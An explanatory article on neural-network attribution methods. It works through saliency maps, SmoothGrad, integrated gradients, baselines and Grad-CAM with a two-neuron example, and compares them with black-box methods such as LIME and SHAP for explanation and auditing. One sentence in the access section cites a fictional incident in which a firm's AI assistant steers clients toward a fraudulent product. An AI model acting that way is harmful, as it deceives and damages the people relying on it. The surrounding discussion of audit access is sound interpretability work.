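# White-box explanation methods for neural networks and how their precision compares with black-box methods

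## What an attribution is and what access to the model adds

An attribution is a list of scores, one per input feature, that measure how much each feature contributed to one prediction of a machine learning model. The features are usually pixels in a photograph, and words or pieces of words in a sentence. For a program that detects malicious Android apps, they might be the permissions an app requests. Researchers compute attributions because a trained neural network is a long series of calculations that nobody wrote by hand, and a doctor can't learn from reading them why the network classified a particular scan as showing a tumour.

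White-box methods compute the scores from the network's weights, activations or gradients. The main ones are gradient saliency, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients, class activation maps and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). Black-box methods, such as LIME, SHAP and LEMNA, only send inputs to the model and read its outputs. White-box methods have more information about the model, so it seems they should give better scores. This is hard to test because the correct scores for a real network are unknown and people mean several different things by a "precise" explanation.

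### How a network turns an input into a prediction

A neural network takes in a list of numbers and returns another list of numbers. Its basic unit, the neuron, multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the products and a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through an activation function. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) describes deep networks as built entirely by repeating this step. A common activation function is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Neurons side by side make a layer, and the outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next. The values that the neurons produce for a given input are called activations. Training sets the weights and biases, which stay fixed when an attribution is computed.

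The last layer of a classifier produces a raw score for each class, called a logit. A final formula turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one. The probability of "cat" can therefore rise just because the logit for "dog" fell, so an attribution for the probability can differ from one for the logit.

Two neurons are enough for a working example. Take two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and let the network compute

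f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1).

Both neurons add up the inputs with weights of 1, the second has a bias of −1, and the output layer subtracts the second neuron's output from the first's. We treat f as the logit. At the input (1, 1), the first neuron gives ReLU(2) = 2 and the second gives ReLU(1) = 1, so the output is 2 − 1 = 1. This calculation from input to output is the forward pass.

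The gradient lists the slope for each input, which is the rate at which the output changes when that input moves a tiny amount and the others stay fixed. The network's software computes it with a backward pass, which starts at the output and multiplies slopes together layer by layer (the chain rule of calculus). At the point (0.2, 0.3), for instance, the first neuron gives 0.5 and the second gives 0, since 0.5 − 1 is negative. In the backward pass, the output's slope is 1 for the first neuron and −1 for the second. A small increase in x₁ raises the first neuron at a rate of 1 and leaves the second at 0, so the slope for x₁ is 1 × 1 + (−1) × 0 = 1. The slope for x₂ is the same, so the gradient there is (1, 1).

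Engineers normally use the backward pass for training, where it computes the gradient of the network's error with respect to the weights (*Mathematics of Data Science*, 2026). Explanation methods keep the weights fixed and propagate gradients back to the input. The backward pass is efficient. According to *Build Your Own Neural Network From Scratch* (2026), it makes the computation needed for a training step proportional to that needed for a prediction.

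Someone who sees only outputs can still estimate the gradient by changing each input slightly in turn and recording how the output changes. For a 100 by 100 pixel greyscale image, that takes about 10,000 queries instead of one backward pass. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) observe in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that several black-box attacks are slow ways of estimating a gradient that white-box access gives directly. Access to gradients therefore mostly improves speed and accuracy. Access to weights and activations adds information that outputs cannot provide, because two networks can return the same output for every possible input and still differ internally.

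### What the scores stand for

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the usual formal definition. Let F be the network's output, x = (x₁, …, xₙ) the input and x′ a second input, called the baseline. An attribution of the prediction at x relative to x′ is a vector (a₁, …, aₙ) in which aᵢ is the contribution of xᵢ to F(x). A negative aᵢ means that the feature xᵢ counted against the prediction.

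Blaming a cause involves a comparison with the case where the cause is absent, and the baseline supplies that case. A network has no built-in way to represent an absent pixel, so the user has to choose a baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues suggest a black image for vision models and a vector of zeros for text. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, advise choosing it by asking what one wants to measure differences against. They use zeros for handwritten digits, where zero is the background, but for DNA sequences they use the background frequencies of the four letters or shuffled copies of the sequence. Some methods, such as the plain gradient, have no baseline. Shrikumar and colleagues count this against the gradient, since it describes the output only for inputs very close to the original.

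Many methods also aim for conservation, which means that the scores add up to the output, or to its difference from the baseline output: a₁ + … + aₙ = F(x) − F(x′). *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (Camburu, 2020) gives the example of a model that rates the review "The movie was very good" at 4 stars, with an attribution of 3 to "good" and 1 to "very". Conservation constrains only the total, so an attribution of all 4 stars to "movie" would also satisfy it.

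### Who can see what

The terms black-box and white-box come from security and software testing. Casper and colleagues define black-box access as the ability to design inputs, query the system and analyse the outputs. White-box access, in their definition, covers the weights, activations and gradients and the ability to train the model further.

Researchers do not agree on what counts as "grey-box" access, which lies between white-box and black-box. Casper and colleagues use the term for partial views of a model's inner workings, such as some activations or the probabilities from which a language model samples its words. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, use it for access to logs, prompts and other records of a deployed system, but not to the model's weights. The most useful definition for attributions comes from Chockler, Kelly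 and colleagues (2026), who in *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers* apply the term to tools that need discretionary information such as the gradient. They class integrated gradients as grey-box because it needs only the model's classification and its gradient.

Most authors use "white-box" less strictly, for any method that uses weights, activations or gradients. Camburu, for example, lists integrated gradients among the white-box methods. However, a good result for integrated gradients is evidence for the value of gradients and provides little evidence about the value of seeing the weights.

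| What is visible | Who typically has it | Methods it makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | Customers of a hosted model, most outside auditors | LIME, SHAP, LEMNA |
| Outputs and input gradients | Users of an interface that returns gradients | The above, plus gradient saliency, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients |
| Weights, activations and gradients | Developers, users of open-weight models | All of the above, plus class activation maps and LRP |

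Developers have full access to their models. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model, meaning one whose weights the developer has published, also has all the access these methods need. Such a user often lacks the training data, but none of the methods needs the full training set. A customer of a hosted model has the least access. Chockler and colleagues point out that a proprietary system may return only its top class. If it does, even the nudging trick fails, because a tiny change to one pixel will almost never change the label.

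Outsiders who want to check a model usually have the same access as a customer. Dehghantanha and Homayoun describe a fictional incident in which a financial firm's AI assistant steers clients toward a fraudulent product. The model's provider investigates with white-box access, the firm with its own logs and prompts, and the regulator with only inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues reported that, as of January 2024, developers who brought in external auditors had given them black-box access and limited documentation. To address the fear of leaks, they propose "de facto white-box" access, which lets an auditor run any computation on the model but not copy its parameters. An auditor with this access could use every method in the table.

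### The claim that white-box methods are more precise

In *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Deep Learning in Security*, Warnecke, Arp and colleagues (2019) compared explanation methods on malware and vulnerability detectors. They write that black-box methods "rest on an approximation of the function" and can omit valuable information that the architecture and parameters provide. White-box methods, they write, do not rely on approximations and "directly compute explanations" on the structure of the network.

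Camburu writes more cautiously that black-box methods apply to more models but give "potentially less accurate explanations", because they can pick up correlations between inputs and predictions that do not reflect the model's inner workings. Casper and colleagues make a similar argument about audits. They argue that black-box explanations are often unreliable and that white-box access improves the available tools by adding gradient-based techniques.

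Anyone who holds the weights can also run LIME, so extra access cannot make the best available explanation worse. This toolbox argument is hard to dispute, but Warnecke and colleagues make the stronger, disputed claim that white-box methods themselves give more precise attributions than black-box methods when run on the same model and input.

The argument from approximation is relevant here but incomplete. A black-box method estimates its scores from a limited number of queries, so they contain error. A white-box method computes its quantity exactly, or close to it, but that quantity may not be the feature's contribution. A gradient, for example, is an exact slope, and computing it more precisely doesn't settle whether a slope is a contribution. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), a discussion of access in AI auditing, notes that the results of black-box audits are sure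 to be faithful to how the system would behave in practice. The approximation enters afterwards, when the method turns a sample of outputs into scores. In June 2026, Chockler and colleagues still listed it as a research question whether black-box methods can reach white-box quality.

### What "precise" can mean

In this debate, "precision" can refer to at least three properties of an explanation, and a method can have one without the others. None of them is a classifier's precision score, which is the share of flagged cases that are positive.

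The easiest property to measure is whether the method gives the same scores on every run. Warnecke and colleagues call this stability and measure it as the share of top-ranked features that two runs on the same input have in common. They say white-box methods are deterministic by construction, while most black-box methods draw random variations of the input and can return different scores each time. This is broadly right, though SmoothGrad, a white-box method, deliberately adds random noise. Stability doesn't make a method correct, however. A method that always gave the top score to the first pixel would be perfectly stable but useless, and fixing the random seed makes LIME repeatable without making it more correct.

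Another property, known as localisation, is whether the attribution falls on the right object. Researchers measure it by drawing a box around the dog in a picture, for example, and computing the share of the attribution inside the box. But the box marks where a person would look, which may not be what the model used. When Sundararajan and colleagues applied their method to a picture of a cabbage butterfly, it also highlighted the leaf, which may well have contributed to the prediction. One well-known classifier learned to recognise horses by a copyright tag in the corner of the photograph, so a correct attribution for it would fall on the tag and fail the test. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) objects more generally that prior human knowledge is independent of the model, so checking an explanation against it measures plausibility.

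The claim is about whether an attribution matches what the model actually used, which the literature mostly calls faithfulness. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) shows why confusing faithfulness with plausibility is dangerous, using the example of a judge who receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation. If the explanation is convincing but does not reflect the model's reasoning, the judge may be worse off than with any other combination of plausibility and faithfulness. Faithfulness is also the hardest of these properties to measure. Nobody can observe a network's reasoning directly, so, as *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) explains, researchers rely on proxies that make different assumptions, and the results can vary with the task and the model.

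Part of the difficulty remains even when the model is completely transparent, as the two-neuron network shows. Its output rises from 0 at (0, 0) to 1 when the inputs sum to 1, and stays at 1 for any larger sum. At (1, 1), setting either x₁ or x₂ to zero leaves the output at 1, and it falls to 0 only when both are zero. Shrikumar and colleagues use a network of this type to show what happens when inputs saturate, meaning that together they exceed what is needed to bring the output to its maximum. Similarly, a film review might contain both "excellent" and "superb" when either word alone would earn the top rating.

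One can say that x₁ contributed nothing at (1, 1), since the output would have been the same without it, or that it deserves a share of the credit, since the two features together took the output from 0 to 1 and the formula treats them alike. Camburu gives a similar example, a made-up sentiment model that outputs 0.7 if a review contains "nice", 0.6 if it contains only "good", and 0 otherwise. For a review with both words, which scores 0.7, either "nice" is the only word that matters, or "good" matters too, because it would have kept the score at 0.6 if "nice" had been missing. Camburu concludes that a prediction can have more than one correct attribution, and that different families of methods implicitly target different ones. If that is right, two methods can disagree about f at (1, 1) without either being wrong, and the disagreement may have nothing to do with how much access each has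 to the network.

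## Gradient methods: saliency maps, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients

Gradient methods turn the slopes from a backward pass into scores. A saliency map uses the slopes at the input itself, SmoothGrad averages them over noisy copies of the input, and integrated gradients adds them up along a line from a baseline to the input. For the two-neuron network f at (1, 1), where the output is 1, a saliency map gives both features a score of 0. SmoothGrad gives each about 0.08 if the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, and integrated gradients gives each 0.5 if the baseline is (0, 0). All these scores are correct, but they measure different quantities, and those measured by SmoothGrad and integrated gradients depend on settings the user chooses.

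### Saliency maps

*Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) starts from a linear model, F(x) = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b, in which the size of the weight wᵢ shows how much pixel i matters. A deep network is not linear, but a linear function approximates it very close to a given image, and the weights of that function are the slopes in the gradient. A small change to a pixel with a large slope moves the class score a lot.

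Computing the map takes one forward pass, which gives the logit F of the class to explain, and one backward pass, which gives the slope of F with respect to each pixel. The score of pixel i is the absolute value of this slope, |∂F/∂xᵢ|. A colour pixel has three slopes, for red, green and blue, and Simonyan and colleagues keep the largest absolute value. This method requires the least computation in the family.

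They also used the maps to find objects in the 2013 ImageNet localisation challenge, although their network had been trained only on image labels. Their entry had an error rate of 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winner, which did not have that restriction. Steep slopes therefore tend to lie on the object. However, this is evidence about localisation, and the boxes also depended on a separate colour-segmentation algorithm that spread the bright spots over the rest of the object.

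Saliency maps usually look noisy, with bright pixels scattered over the background. In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) considered two explanations. The network may really rely on those scattered pixels, in which case the map is accurate despite looking noisy, or the slope at a single point may be a poor measure of importance. To examine the second explanation, they gradually added noise to a photograph, keeping it too faint for a person to see, and tracked the slopes for one pixel. The network classified every image along the way correctly, but the slopes varied widely, even compared with the largest slope anywhere in the image.

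Such swings are likely in networks built from ReLUs. Each ReLU is either on or off, and the gradient jumps when one switches. In f, the gradient drops from (1, 1) to (0, 0) as the sum of the inputs passes 1. A large network has many ReLUs, and there is no reason to expect training to make the slopes vary smoothly.

Saturation is the more serious fault. At (1, 1) both neurons of f are on, and their contributions to the slope, 1 and −1, cancel. The resulting gradient of (0, 0) correctly shows that small changes to x₁ or x₂ have no effect there, but it accounts for none of the output of 1. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) illustrates the same problem in Inception V4, a large image classifier, by plotting its output as a photograph fades in from black. The output for the correct class climbs while the picture is still dark, then flattens, so it barely changes around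 full brightness, where a saliency map measures the slope.

### Gradient times input

A common variant multiplies each slope by the feature's value, so the score is xᵢ × ∂F/∂xᵢ. In a linear model this is wᵢxᵢ, exactly what the feature adds to the output. The method also works for f at (0.2, 0.3), where both slopes are 1 and the scores, 0.2 and 0.3, sum to the output of 0.5.

Multiplying the gradient by the input fails at (1, 1) for the same reason as the plain gradient, since 1 × 0 is still 0. Each feature's score also drops abruptly, from 0.49 at (0.49, 0.49) to 0 at (0.51, 0.51), although the output only rises from 0.98 to 1. Shrikumar and colleagues describe a jump in the other direction, in a single ReLU with a bias of −10. Just above x = 10, the output is barely more than zero, but the score of x jumps from 0 to slightly over 10, and the bias scores −10.

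*Not Just a Black Box* (2016) points out that guided backpropagation can also mislead where the local gradient is zero. This variant discards negative signals at each ReLU during the backward pass.

Multiplying by the input gives every zero-valued pixel a score of zero. If zero stands for black, the map for a correctly recognised black ball on a white background will never highlight the ball. Smilkov and colleagues give this example and also warn that the multiplication can make the photograph's own edges appear in the map. The map then looks sharper, but some of the sharpness comes from the photograph rather than the network.

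### SmoothGrad

If slopes fluctuate over distances too small to see, an average over a small neighbourhood should be more meaningful than the value at one point. SmoothGrad computes that average by sampling:

SGᵢ(x) = (1/n) × [∂F(x + ε₁)/∂xᵢ + … + ∂F(x + εₙ)/∂xᵢ]

Each ε is a new sample of random noise with mean zero and standard deviation σ. SmoothGrad makes n noisy copies of the image, computes a gradient for each and averages the results, so it takes n times as much computation as a saliency map.

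The user chooses the noise level σ and the number of noisy copies n. Smilkov and colleagues found that a σ of 10% to 20% of the range between the darkest and brightest pixel values usually gave clear maps on Inception v3, though the best level varied from image to image. They saw little further change beyond 50 copies. On ImageNet photographs, maps of the slopes' absolute values looked clearer than signed maps, possibly because a dark ball on a bright background and a bright ball on a dark one produce slopes of opposite sign. They also capped extreme values at the 99th percentile, because a few outliers can make the rest of the map almost black.

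SmoothGrad's scores for the two-neuron network depend heavily on σ, the standard deviation of the noise. At (1, 1), adding noise with σ = 0.5 to each input makes their sum vary around 2 with a standard deviation of about 0.71. The slope is 1 when the noisy sum falls between 0 and 1, which happens for 7.6% of copies, and 0 otherwise, so SmoothGrad gives each feature a score of 0.076. The score would be 0.16 with σ = 1 and 0.0002 with σ = 0.2. If the features run from 0 to 1, the recommended noise level means a σ of at most 0.2, so SmoothGrad would barely reduce the saturation problem. The scores also do not add up to the output for any of these values of σ.

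The score also has sampling error. With σ = 0.5 and 50 noisy copies, only about four land where f has a nonzero slope, so the typical error is about half the score.

The original evidence for SmoothGrad was visual. Smilkov and colleagues inspected 200 random images and judged SmoothGrad's maps more coherent than those of the plain gradient or integrated gradients. In images with two recognisable objects, SmoothGrad also separated the evidence for each object better than the alternatives did. The researchers acknowledged that they had no ground truth to measure against, and that the sharpening might have other causes, such as noise affecting some textures more than others.

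A saliency map can match what people expect without showing what the network relied on. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* gives an example with images of handwritten digits in which the brightness of the top left corner encoded the correct answer. A network trained on these images reached over 99% accuracy, and removing the corner patch confirmed that the network relied heavily on it. A gradient-based attribution marked the corner, while an ordinary edge detector, which doesn't use the network at all, traced the digits neatly, as people would expect a map to do.

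*Noise-adding Methods of Saliency Map as Series of Higher Order Partial Derivative* (2018) derives that SmoothGrad approximately returns the original gradient plus a series of terms made from the gradient's second, fourth and higher even-order derivatives, with weights that grow with σ. On this analysis, SmoothGrad does not simply smooth the gradient. However, the derivation assumes a function that can be differentiated many times, and a ReLU network is not differentiable at its kinks.

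A more practical flaw, described in *AdaptGrad* (2024), is that noise can push pixel values outside the valid range. If the features of f must lie between 0 and 1, more than three-quarters of the noisy copies of (1, 1) at σ = 0.5 have at least one value outside that range. The network was never trained on such inputs. *AdaptGrad* attributes a noise component of up to 12.6% in SmoothGrad's maps to these samples and proposes adapting the noise to avoid them. Averaging over random copies also makes SmoothGrad mathematically close to LIME, a black-box method.

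VarGrad, defined in *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (2018), takes the variance of the slopes across the same noisy copies instead of their mean. For f at (1, 1) with σ = 0.5 it gives about 0.07 per feature. That is close to SmoothGrad's score here, but the two differ in a linear model, where every copy has the same slopes and VarGrad therefore gives every feature zero, however large its weight. *Noise-adding Methods of Saliency Map as Series of Higher Order Partial Derivative* shows that for smooth functions VarGrad depends only on higher derivatives, not on the gradient. A high score marks a feature whose influence changes near this input, but it doesn't show that the feature had much influence on this prediction, or in which direction.

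### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues dealt with saturation by measuring the slopes before the network saturates as well as after. Their method moves the input in a straight line from the baseline x′ to the actual input x and accumulates the slopes on the way:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

Here α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. The integral is the average slope for feature i along the line, and the factor in front is the change in that feature from baseline to input.

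On the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), both inputs of f equal α and their sum is 2α. The slope with respect to each input is 1 until the sum reaches 1, halfway along the line, and 0 after that, so it averages 0.5. Each input changes by 1, so each scores 0.5. The scores add up to 1, which equals the output's full increase from 0 to 1.

A computer replaces the integral with a sum over m evenly spaced points:

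IGᵢ(x) ≈ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × (1/m) × Σₖ ∂F(x′ + (k/m)(x − x′))/∂xᵢ, for k = 1, …, m

With m = 1 and a baseline of zero, this is gradient times input, which approximates the integral with a single point. With m = 5, the points on the line for f are α = 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1. The gradient is nonzero only at the first two, so each feature scores 0.4.

The error is easy to detect because the exact scores must add up to F(x) − F(x′). Here the approximate scores add up to 0.8 and the output rose by 1, leaving a gap of 0.2. With 25 steps, each feature scores 0.48 and the gap shrinks to 0.04. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend checking the sum every time and raising m if the gap is too large. In their experience, 20 to 300 steps usually came within 5%, but a highly nonlinear translation network needed 100 to 1,000. Each step requires computing one gradient, so integrated gradients can take hundreds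 of times as long as a saliency map, although the software can process many steps at once.

The check can miss errors of opposite sign in different features, because they cancel in the total, and it cannot show whether the baseline was sensible.

One application of integrated gradients produced an independently verifiable finding. In a network that predicts whether a molecule is active against a particular target, such as a protein, several atoms received identical scores although they had different neighbours. The cause was a flaw in the architecture, which did not fully combine the features of atoms and atom pairs, so all atoms of the same type with the same numbers of bonds contributed identically. In another application, a network that sorted questions by the type of answer they required had learned to treat the word "charles" as a sign of a yes/no question.

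### What the axioms guarantee

Sundararajan and colleagues began with properties that a good attribution should have and looked for a method that satisfied them, rather than relying on experiments of this kind. They could not think of an experiment that separated the possible explanations for a result. An odd-looking attribution may come from a fault in the method or from odd behavior in the network, and deleting the top-scored pixels may lower the output simply because the network is reacting to an unnatural picture.

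| Axiom | What it requires | Plain gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity (a) | If the input and the baseline differ in one feature and their outputs differ, that feature gets a non-zero score | Fails |
| Sensitivity (b), or dummy | A feature that never affects the output gets zero | Satisfies it |
| Implementation invariance | Two networks with the same output for every input get the same scores | Satisfies it |
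| Completeness (conservation) | The scores add up to F(x) − F(x′) | Fails |
| Linearity | The scores for a weighted sum of two networks are the weighted sum of their separate scores | Satisfies it |
| Symmetry | Two interchangeable features with equal values, in both the input and the baseline, get equal scores | Satisfies it |

Integrated gradients satisfies all six. The plain gradient fails sensitivity (a) whenever a single feature takes the network into saturation. For example, raising x₁ from 0 to 2 while x₂ stays at 0 raises the output of f from 0 to 1, but the gradient at (2, 0) is zero. Conservation rules out a zero score for x₁ here, because a feature that changes alone must receive the whole difference in output. Linearity matters for ensembles, which combine the outputs of several models. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) explains that a feature's score for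 the ensemble should be the weighted sum of its scores for the members.

Implementation invariance is the axiom most relevant to the comparison with black-box methods. The function f can also be built as 1 − ReLU(1 − ReLU(x₁ + x₂)), with one neuron feeding the other instead of two side by side. Both versions give the same output for every input, so integrated gradients gives them the same scores. Sundararajan and colleagues consider this an advantage, since training could produce either set of weights by chance. They show that LRP can give different scores for equivalent networks. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) lists SmoothGrad and the black-box method SHAP among the methods that satisfy the axiom.

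A method that satisfies implementation invariance cannot reveal anything about the inside of a network that the outputs do not already determine. Integrated gradients therefore cannot show which of two internal mechanisms produced an output.

The axioms also allow more than one method, because any path from the baseline to the input gives a method with conservation, linearity, implementation invariance and sensitivity (b). If the path for f first raises x₁ to 1 and then x₂, all the credit goes to x₁, because the output has stopped rising by the time x₂ changes. The straight line splits the credit equally. Sundararajan and colleagues prove that it is the only single path that always preserves symmetry.

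Averaging over several paths can also preserve symmetry. The Shapley value, a rule for sharing costs or gains that SHAP adapts, averages each feature's contribution over every order in which the features could switch from baseline to input. For f at (1, 1), this also gives 0.5 to each feature. For min(x₁, x₂) at (1, 3), with a baseline of zero, integrated gradients gives 1 to x₁ and 0 to x₂, while the Shapley value gives 0.5 to each. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one of these results seems somewhat subjective.

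### Choosing a baseline

These guarantees hold for any baseline, including a bad one. Suppose the baseline for f is (0.5, 0.5), the middle of the range, instead of (0, 0). The output there is already 1, the slope is zero along the whole line to the input, and integrated gradients returns (0, 0), just like the saliency map. The sum check still passes, because the scores add up to 0 and the output is the same at both ends of the line. Integrated gradients therefore avoids saturation only if the baseline lies outside the saturated region.

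Sundararajan and colleagues advise choosing a baseline with an output near zero, which would rule out (0.5, 0.5). They say the baseline should also contain no signal, so they suggest a black image for image models. One could imperceptibly alter a picture of a microscope until its score for "elephant" is zero, but attributions relative to that picture would partly describe the microscope. For text they suggest a vector of zeros, which does not correspond to any word, but they found that it works because training tends to give unimportant words small vectors.

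Integrated gradients gives a score of zero to any feature that equals its baseline, because xᵢ − x′ᵢ is zero. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* describes a medical model that has correctly learned that very low blood sugar is dangerous. With an all-zero baseline, a blood sugar reading of 0 would get no credit for the model's warning, although such a level would be fatal. In a photograph of a killer whale, a black baseline gives the black parts of the whale a score of zero. Any other single colour, including the average colour of the training images, does the same to the parts of a picture that match it.

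Up to a point, this is what a baseline is for, since a missing feature shouldn't get credit. But a black pixel may mean either that nothing is there or that something black is, and a fixed baseline treats both as absence.

The article compares several replacements. One sets each pixel to the value farthest from its actual one, so that no pixel matches, but the result is a distorted copy of the picture and hardly represents missing information. A blurred copy represents missing detail more intuitively. However, it gives more weight to fine texture, because pixels that resemble their neighbours barely change when the image is blurred. Random noise isn't biased towards any colour, but some pixels will match it by chance, which leaves specks in the map.

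None of these baselines is clearly best. In the article's test, which removed the top-scored pixels from 1,000 images, random noise and samples of training images did well as baselines. So did the blurred baseline, especially when pixels were removed by blurring. A removal test has to choose what replaces a pixel, and it can favour the baseline that represents absence the same way. Tests with a known answer avoid removal. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (Arras, Osman and Samek, 2020) presents one built from questions about artificial scenes.

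In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) conclude from a survey of the field that "there is no assumption-free feature-attribution method". They want researchers to report the baseline and similar choices with every map.

### Averaging over many baselines

A natural response to chance matches is to average over many baselines. Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, use examples from the training data as the baselines, and call the method expected gradients:

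EGᵢ(x) = average of (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ over random x′ and α

Running integrated gradients with 100 steps for each of 100 baselines would take 10,000 gradient computations. Expected gradients instead averages over a few hundred random draws, each using one training example as the baseline and one point on the line between that example and the input. It still converges more slowly than integrated gradients with a single baseline, and the user needs a sample of the training data.

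Suppose the inputs (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1) are equally common in the training data for f, and each is used as a baseline for the prediction at (1, 1). Only (0, 0) gives the features any credit, because the output is already 1 at the other three. Each feature gets 0.5 with that baseline and 0 with the others, an average of 0.125. The two averages add up to 0.25, the gap between the output at (1, 1) and the average output of 0.75. The attribution now explains why the input scores higher than a typical input rather than why it scores higher than (0, 0).

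Erion and colleagues compared the methods on synthetic data with correlated features, using 18 measures of whether keeping or removing the top-scored features had the expected effect. Expected gradients narrowly beat integrated gradients on 17 of them. On one typical measure, expected gradients scored 3.73, integrated gradients 3.67 and the plain gradient 0.10. In that test, switching from the plain gradient to a path method improved results far more than changing the baseline did.

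When the baselines are noisy copies of the image itself, expected gradients is nearly the same as the version of SmoothGrad that multiplies by the input. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* identifies two remaining differences. SmoothGrad multiplies the gradient by the whole noisy image instead of by the noise alone, and it measures the gradient only at the noisy copy, not at points between the copy and the original.

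### Changing the path

Other researchers kept the baseline and changed the path. On a straight line, every pixel brightens at the same rate, and the half-faded pictures along the way may look unlike anything the network saw in training. *Guided Integrated Gradients* (2021) uses the network's gradients to choose the path, revealing the least important features first, and reports less noise outside the object. More recent methods use image generators to produce a curved path from random noise to the photograph, in the hope that the intermediate pictures look more natural.

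Kavak and Wachinger (2026), in *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?*, asked whether the curved paths were responsible for the reported gains. Generator-based methods both replace the black baseline with noise and curve the path, so either change could explain an improvement. Changing the path between fixed endpoints cannot change the total attribution. It can change how that total is divided among the features, but only if the features interact in their effect on the output.

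They tested the two changes separately on three image collections and two classifiers. First they straightened the paths but kept the endpoints. With a diffusion model as the generator, the straight path was significantly better in 33 of 48 comparisons and worse in 3. With a second generator, PixelDiT, it was better in 10 and worse in 13, and 25 showed no clear difference. These results support their conclusion that curved paths bring no consistent gain, though the PixelDiT results don't show a clear advantage for straight paths either. Next they gave each photograph a noise baseline that the generator had made for a different photograph. This improved the deletion test results in all 12 settings, so the improvement did not come from tailoring the baseline to the image.

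Their own method drops the generator. It runs ordinary integrated gradients from 16 baselines of random noise and averages the scores. It ranked first among 15 methods on seven of nine measures. The deletion test replaces pixels with the average colour, starting with the highest-scored, and records the average probability the network still assigns to the correct class, so a lower number is better.

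| Method | Deletion score, average of six settings |
|---|---|
| Integrated gradients, black baseline | 0.264 |
| Gradient times input | 0.199 |
| Expected gradients, training images | 0.174 |
| Integrated gradients, curved path from PixelDiT | 0.136 |
| Integrated gradients, one random-noise baseline | 0.127 |
| Integrated gradients, 16 random-noise baselines | 0.090 |

Integrated gradients with a black baseline did worse than gradient times input, despite satisfying axioms that gradient times input violates. This is probably because pixels were coded from −1 to 1, so zero meant mid-grey and gradient times input had an implicit grey baseline. A single draw of noise gave most of the improvement over the black baseline and required the same number of gradients, about 100. Sixteen draws required 16 times as many.

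The deletion test may favour the noise baselines, because they centre on mid-grey and the test fills the deleted pixels with an average colour. However, the 16-baseline method also came first on two of the three localisation measures, and its maps changed the most when Kavak and Wachinger asked for an explanation of a different class. Results from two classifiers are still a narrow basis for a general rule. In *Does Explainability Transfer?*, Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026) ran 13 attribution methods on eight image networks and found that rankings from convolutional networks did not reliably carry over to transformers, the architecture that now dominates computer vision.

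## Class activation maps and Grad-CAM

Gradient methods trace the output back through every layer to the pixels. Class activation methods stop earlier, usually at the last convolutional layer, and score the cells of a coarse grid laid over the image. If the network's final layer is simple enough, some of these methods compute exactly how much each cell added to the logit, but the step from cells to pixels is only approximate.

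### Feature maps and the original CAM

A convolutional network slides small filters across an image. Each filter produces a feature map, a grid of activations that are high where the filter's pattern appears. Later maps are smaller and respond to more complex patterns, such as parts of objects. In VGG-16, an image classifier common in this research, the last maps for a 224 by 224 pixel image measure 14 by 14 cells.

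VGG-16 passes these cells through several fully connected layers, which mix all the positions. Some networks instead use global average pooling, which reduces each map to its average. A single linear layer then multiplies each average by a class weight and adds up the products to get the class's logit. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015) used this simpler design in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* to divide the logit among positions. Their method, class activation mapping (CAM), applies the class weights to the maps themselves instead of to their averages.

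Suppose the last convolutional layer produces two maps of 2 by 2 cells:

A¹ = [[4, 0], [0, 0]] and A² = [[0, 0], [0, 2]]

The averages are 1 and 0.5. With class weights of 2 and 1 for "dog", the logit is 2 × 1 + 1 × 0.5 = 2.5. The class activation map is

CAM = 2 × A¹ + 1 × A² = [[8, 0], [0, 2]]

The grid's four cells average 2.5, the same as the logit, because averaging before or after the weighting gives the same result. The top left cell therefore contributed 80% of the logit and the bottom right cell 20%. The last step enlarges the grid to the size of the image and displays it as a heatmap.

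This division works only if the pooled averages feed directly into the logit. With another ReLU layer in between, a feature map no longer has one fixed class weight. Zhou and colleagues therefore replaced the fully connected layers of several networks with pooling and retrained them. The classification error rose from 31.2% to 33.4% for VGGnet and from 42.6% to 51.1% for AlexNet. Adding two convolutional layers reduced AlexNet's error to 44.9%. The class activation map also explains the retrained network, which may rely on different parts of the image than the original did.

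### Grad-CAM

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, removed the need for retraining by using gradients in place of the class weights. A forward pass produces the feature maps and the logit y. A partial backward pass, from the logit to the last convolutional layer, gives the slope of y for every cell of every map. Grad-CAM averages the slopes within each map to get a weight for that map:

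αₖ = (1/Z) × Σᵢⱼ ∂y/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ

Here Z is the number of cells in a map. The method then adds up the weighted maps and sets negative totals to zero:

Grad-CAM = ReLU(α₁A¹ + α₂A² + …)

Finally, it enlarges the result to image size by interpolating between cells.

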